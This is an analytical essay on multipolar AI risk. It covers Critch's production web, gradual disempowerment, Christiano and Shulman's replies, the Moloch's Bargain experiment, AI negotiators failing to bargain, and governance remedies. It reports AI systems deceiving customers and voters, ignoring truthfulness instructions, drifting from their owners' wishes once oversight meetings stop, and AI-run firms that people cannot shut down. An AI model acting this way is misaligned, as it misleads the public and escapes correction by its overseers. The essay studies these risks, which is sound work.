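| 20% | 24 |
| 50% | 11 |

Governments would have centuries to react if the advantage were 1 per cent, but about a decade if it were 50 per cent. But a market run by AI would not be a disaster in itself, because people could still own the firms and spend the profits. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of how people would also lose control of what the firms do.

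### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to explain this with a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, software can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals with each other faster than people can follow, and those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their remaining workers and give them generous severance pay.

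For a while almost everyone is pleased, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators can't work out how the companies operate, and it is hard to prove in court that the companies harm consumers. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

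Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to keep one member away from it.

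If he is right, shutting down or fixing one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take the same step. He therefore recommends both reducing the pressure to compete and making each system care about human survival.

The different versions don't test the theory, because Critch kept the competitive pressure in all of them. A review of the post objects that he assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to the changes. This would move the economy towards the upper rows of the table.

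### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons why companies and governments currently serve people, a subject Critch says little about in his stories. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people completely. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human labour.

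In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. AI could weaken this link in several ways. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social contributions and minimum wages for people but not for AI. If young people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

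States depend on people too. If a general strike halved what human workers produce, a government funded entirely by taxes on their work would lose half its revenue, while one that got a tenth of its revenue that way would lose 5 per cent. Soldiers and police officers can also limit what a government does to its citizens by refusing orders, but automated forces might not refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those that are funded by oil and so need their citizens' consent less. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that democracy must decay. Norway has plenty of oil money and a strong democracy, though it was democratic before it found the oil. Countries that already have good institutions when AI takes over most work may be better protected.

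The same argument applies to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts became training data, and a few lines of prompting are enough to make some other companies' models behave like Sydney.

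A healthy state may not be able to restrain the economy, and voters may not be able to restrain the state, because influence runs in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape public opinion and the law. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the problem of lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs them.

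People could become richer while this happens. If their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share of it falls by 98%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. The disempowerment becomes *absolute* when people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because firms run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a lot to assume, because mass unemployment could cause a political revolt, or a fall in consumer spending could cause a financial crisis, while people still had enough power to change course. Anyone who expects the process to continue has to explain how it would survive such shocks.

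### Would aligned systems warn their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known reply to Critch in the comments on his post. He said that every story of this kind contains some problem, other than cooperation itself, that people would want to cooperate to solve. In the production web, that problem is that the AI systems don't serve their owners. A company aligned with its shareholders could automate as fully and produce as efficiently as any rival, but would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If the whole industry was heading for disaster, an aligned chief executive would tell the board and help it negotiate with other companies.

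Christiano also thinks that looking after people would cost very little. He imagines that owners save and reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one owner saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimates that this owner's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31 per cent. Either way, generous owners would keep a large part of their share for a very long time, and Christiano adds that taxes and wars usually redistribute far more.

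Carl Shulman extended the argument to governments. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided a nuclear war with each other. If their AI advisers told them that unregulated competition would kill them and everyone else, they would have the motive and the strength to stop it. Shulman made an exception for cases where AI lets small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone can stop them.

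This is a convincing objection to the production web as Critch first described it. In his post, the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from their training, which sounds like AI that doesn't work as intended.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition lowers the degree people will accept. In his example, a board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct any misunderstandings. The meetings slow the company down and rivals have stopped holding theirs, so the board stops too, even though the executive warns against it. Every board would like all the others to keep meeting, but they fail to agree on this, and competition law may hinder such an agreement.

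Small errors can then accumulate. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of the match between a company's conduct and its owners' wishes. If a meeting after every hundred decisions fully restores the match, the match never falls below 99 per cent. Without meetings, only 37 per cent remains after 10,000 decisions. This assumes that the errors never cancel out.

Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy with each step while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. So the two men disagree partly about what "misalignment" means. They agree that better alignment and better cooperation would both help. Boards could safely drop the meetings if systems didn't drift, and a binding agreement to keep the meetings would let them manage with less well-aligned systems.

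They also disagree about costs. Christiano calculates the cost of giving people part of what the economy produces, but not the cost of waiting for people to decide. A company might be able to spend 4 per cent of its income on human needs for centuries, but lose most of its customers within a year if every deal had to wait a day for human approval. Only very well aligned systems would make such approval unnecessary.

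Critch also suggested that the industries most focused on production in rival countries might cooperate better than the countries do, because they share a simple goal. Christiano asked for a concrete example and pointed out that an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would do worse than one that sold them. Critch said that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. Ordinary profit-seeking companies would do that too, so this doesn't show that a shared focus on production gives companies an advantage.

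Personal estimates of the danger vary widely and can change quickly. In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave a chance of 10 per cent or more that a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century. Kulveit and colleagues quote him in 2024 as giving a 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

Christiano and Shulman's reply is much more reassuring for owners and political leaders than for everyone else. An aligned system would warn its owner of danger, but it might also help the owner ignore people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs. That outcome would be terrible for most people, but it would not be a collective action problem, because the owners would prefer it. Owners are not necessarily safe in the long run either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs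 in the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Nobody can yet observe an economy run by AI, but experiments can show how competition affects today's systems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win customers, votes and attention in simulated contests, and the models became more successful and less honest.

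| Contest | Gain from training | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models' success and deception rose together even when the instructions told them to be truthful. El and Zou describe the result as a race to the bottom, which fits if honest messages lose to dishonest ones. But the figures don't establish that, because the models may also have learned to write more clearly or choose better arguments. Researchers could check this by leaving every deceptive message out of the training and measuring how much of the gain remains. If most of it remained, sellers would lose little under a rule against deception.

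The contests were simulated, so the results may not carry over to real customers and voters. Real customers can return a bad product, warn others about the seller or go to court, all of which make deception less profitable. The largest increase, 188.6 per cent, is also relative, so it could mean going from 2 misleading posts in a hundred to about 6, or from 20 to about 58.

The models in the experiment ignored the instruction to be truthful, so it is not a clean example of competition between systems that work as intended. A seller who wanted honest advertising would have received a faulty product, as Christiano's argument suggests, but one who cared only about sales would have got what they wanted. Competition could then pressure honest sellers to use the same model. The experiment doesn't show whether honest sellers would go out of business, so it is not evidence of selection.

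### Conflict between AI systems that fail to strike a bargain

AI systems could also cause a disaster without any race or selection, by fighting when both sides would have preferred a deal. Torges discusses this risk in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

Suppose two states both claim a territory worth 100, and each lets an AI system negotiate on its behalf. Each side would lose 20 in a war, whoever won. If both systems estimate that their own state has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each state expects 30 from a war, so any division that gives both more than 30 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose each system has secret evidence of its own side's strength and estimates that side's chance of winning at 80 per cent. Each state then expects 60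 from a war. No division of 100 can give both of them 60, so they fight, and on average they end up with 30 each.

The systems could avoid this by sharing their evidence, but even a perfectly loyal negotiator may have good reasons not to. It could get better terms by exaggerating its side's strength, and it could lose a war by revealing a secret weapon that the other side then learns to counter. Threats create a similar problem. As in a game of chicken, each system may bind itself to accept no less than 70, hoping that the other will give way. If both do this, no deal is possible.

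The two states in such a conflict disagree about who would win, so they need a trustworthy way to compare their strength without revealing secrets, or an arbitrator whose decision both have agreed to accept. A minimum safety standard or a promise of good intentions would not help them. The conflict is neither a race to the bottom nor selection, because the states may meet only once and neither has to lower a standard or replace the other.

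Critch gives a faster example, the *flash war*. Two countries deter each other with systems that retaliate automatically, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills everyone. The result is the same if human officers press the buttons but rely on the same faulty warnings. One commenter imagined a version in which well-meaning AI advisers honestly persuade their governments to adopt threats of automatic retaliation. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much to systems so bad at predicting the consequences. The commenter replied that leaders might trust the systems because they do well at other tasks. That seems a danger because nuclear crises are too rare to provide much of a track record.

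Torges argues that today's developers are in a better position to prevent such conflicts than the more far-sighted systems that may succeed them, although success isn't guaranteed. Developers could build separate systems compatible enough to avoid costly conflict, or build a single system together. The joint system looks better for the world, but developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. They would also have to agree on whose goals a joint system should serve, and that negotiation could fail in the same way. Suggested remedies include making developers more aware of the problem and helping them reach agreements.

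### One authority or many institutions

Both selection and failed bargains seem to call for an authority that can overrule the competitors. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy for harmful evolution is a globally coordinated policy that changes what makes future beings successful. A single dominant authority, such as Alexander's gardener, could impose such a policy on every competitor and settle disputes before they turned into wars.

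However, Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who turn to the state for protection from an AI economy become more dependent on the state while the state becomes less dependent on them. This problem would be worse under a world authority. It would not need people's work, taxes or military service, and if its goals were bad, people could not move to another country or get help from a rival power.

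Alternatively, many institutions could change what competition rewards. Kulveit and colleagues discuss compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates. If firms run by AI grow 5 per cent a year faster than others, a tax that removes this advantage would stop them from displacing firms run by people. But if only one country imposed the tax, it would hold back its own companies while foreign ones kept their advantage. The more profitable it is to leave decisions to AI, the harder companies will try to avoid such rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these rules to be mainly stopgaps.

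Kulveit and colleagues also propose giving people AI representatives that can argue for their interests as fast as the systems around them operate, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Measurements like these would help show which row of the first table is closest to the truth. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Competition can be part of the solution. Critch supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which organisations compete to find good ways of regulating AI. This would work only if lax regulators lost business. If AI companies could choose whichever regulator asked least of them, regulators would compete by loosening their rules, as US states did in the contest for company charters that Brandeis described.

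Whether many institutions are safer than one depends on how far a single failure can spread. Suppose any authority has a 20 per cent chance of failing badly. With one world authority, that is also the chance of a worldwide disaster. With ten independent regional authorities, the chance that all of them fail is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one fails is 89 per cent. Ten are much safer than one if the other regions can contain a failure, for example by refusing to trade with companies from the region where it happened, but more dangerous if companies from a single lax region can take over every market.
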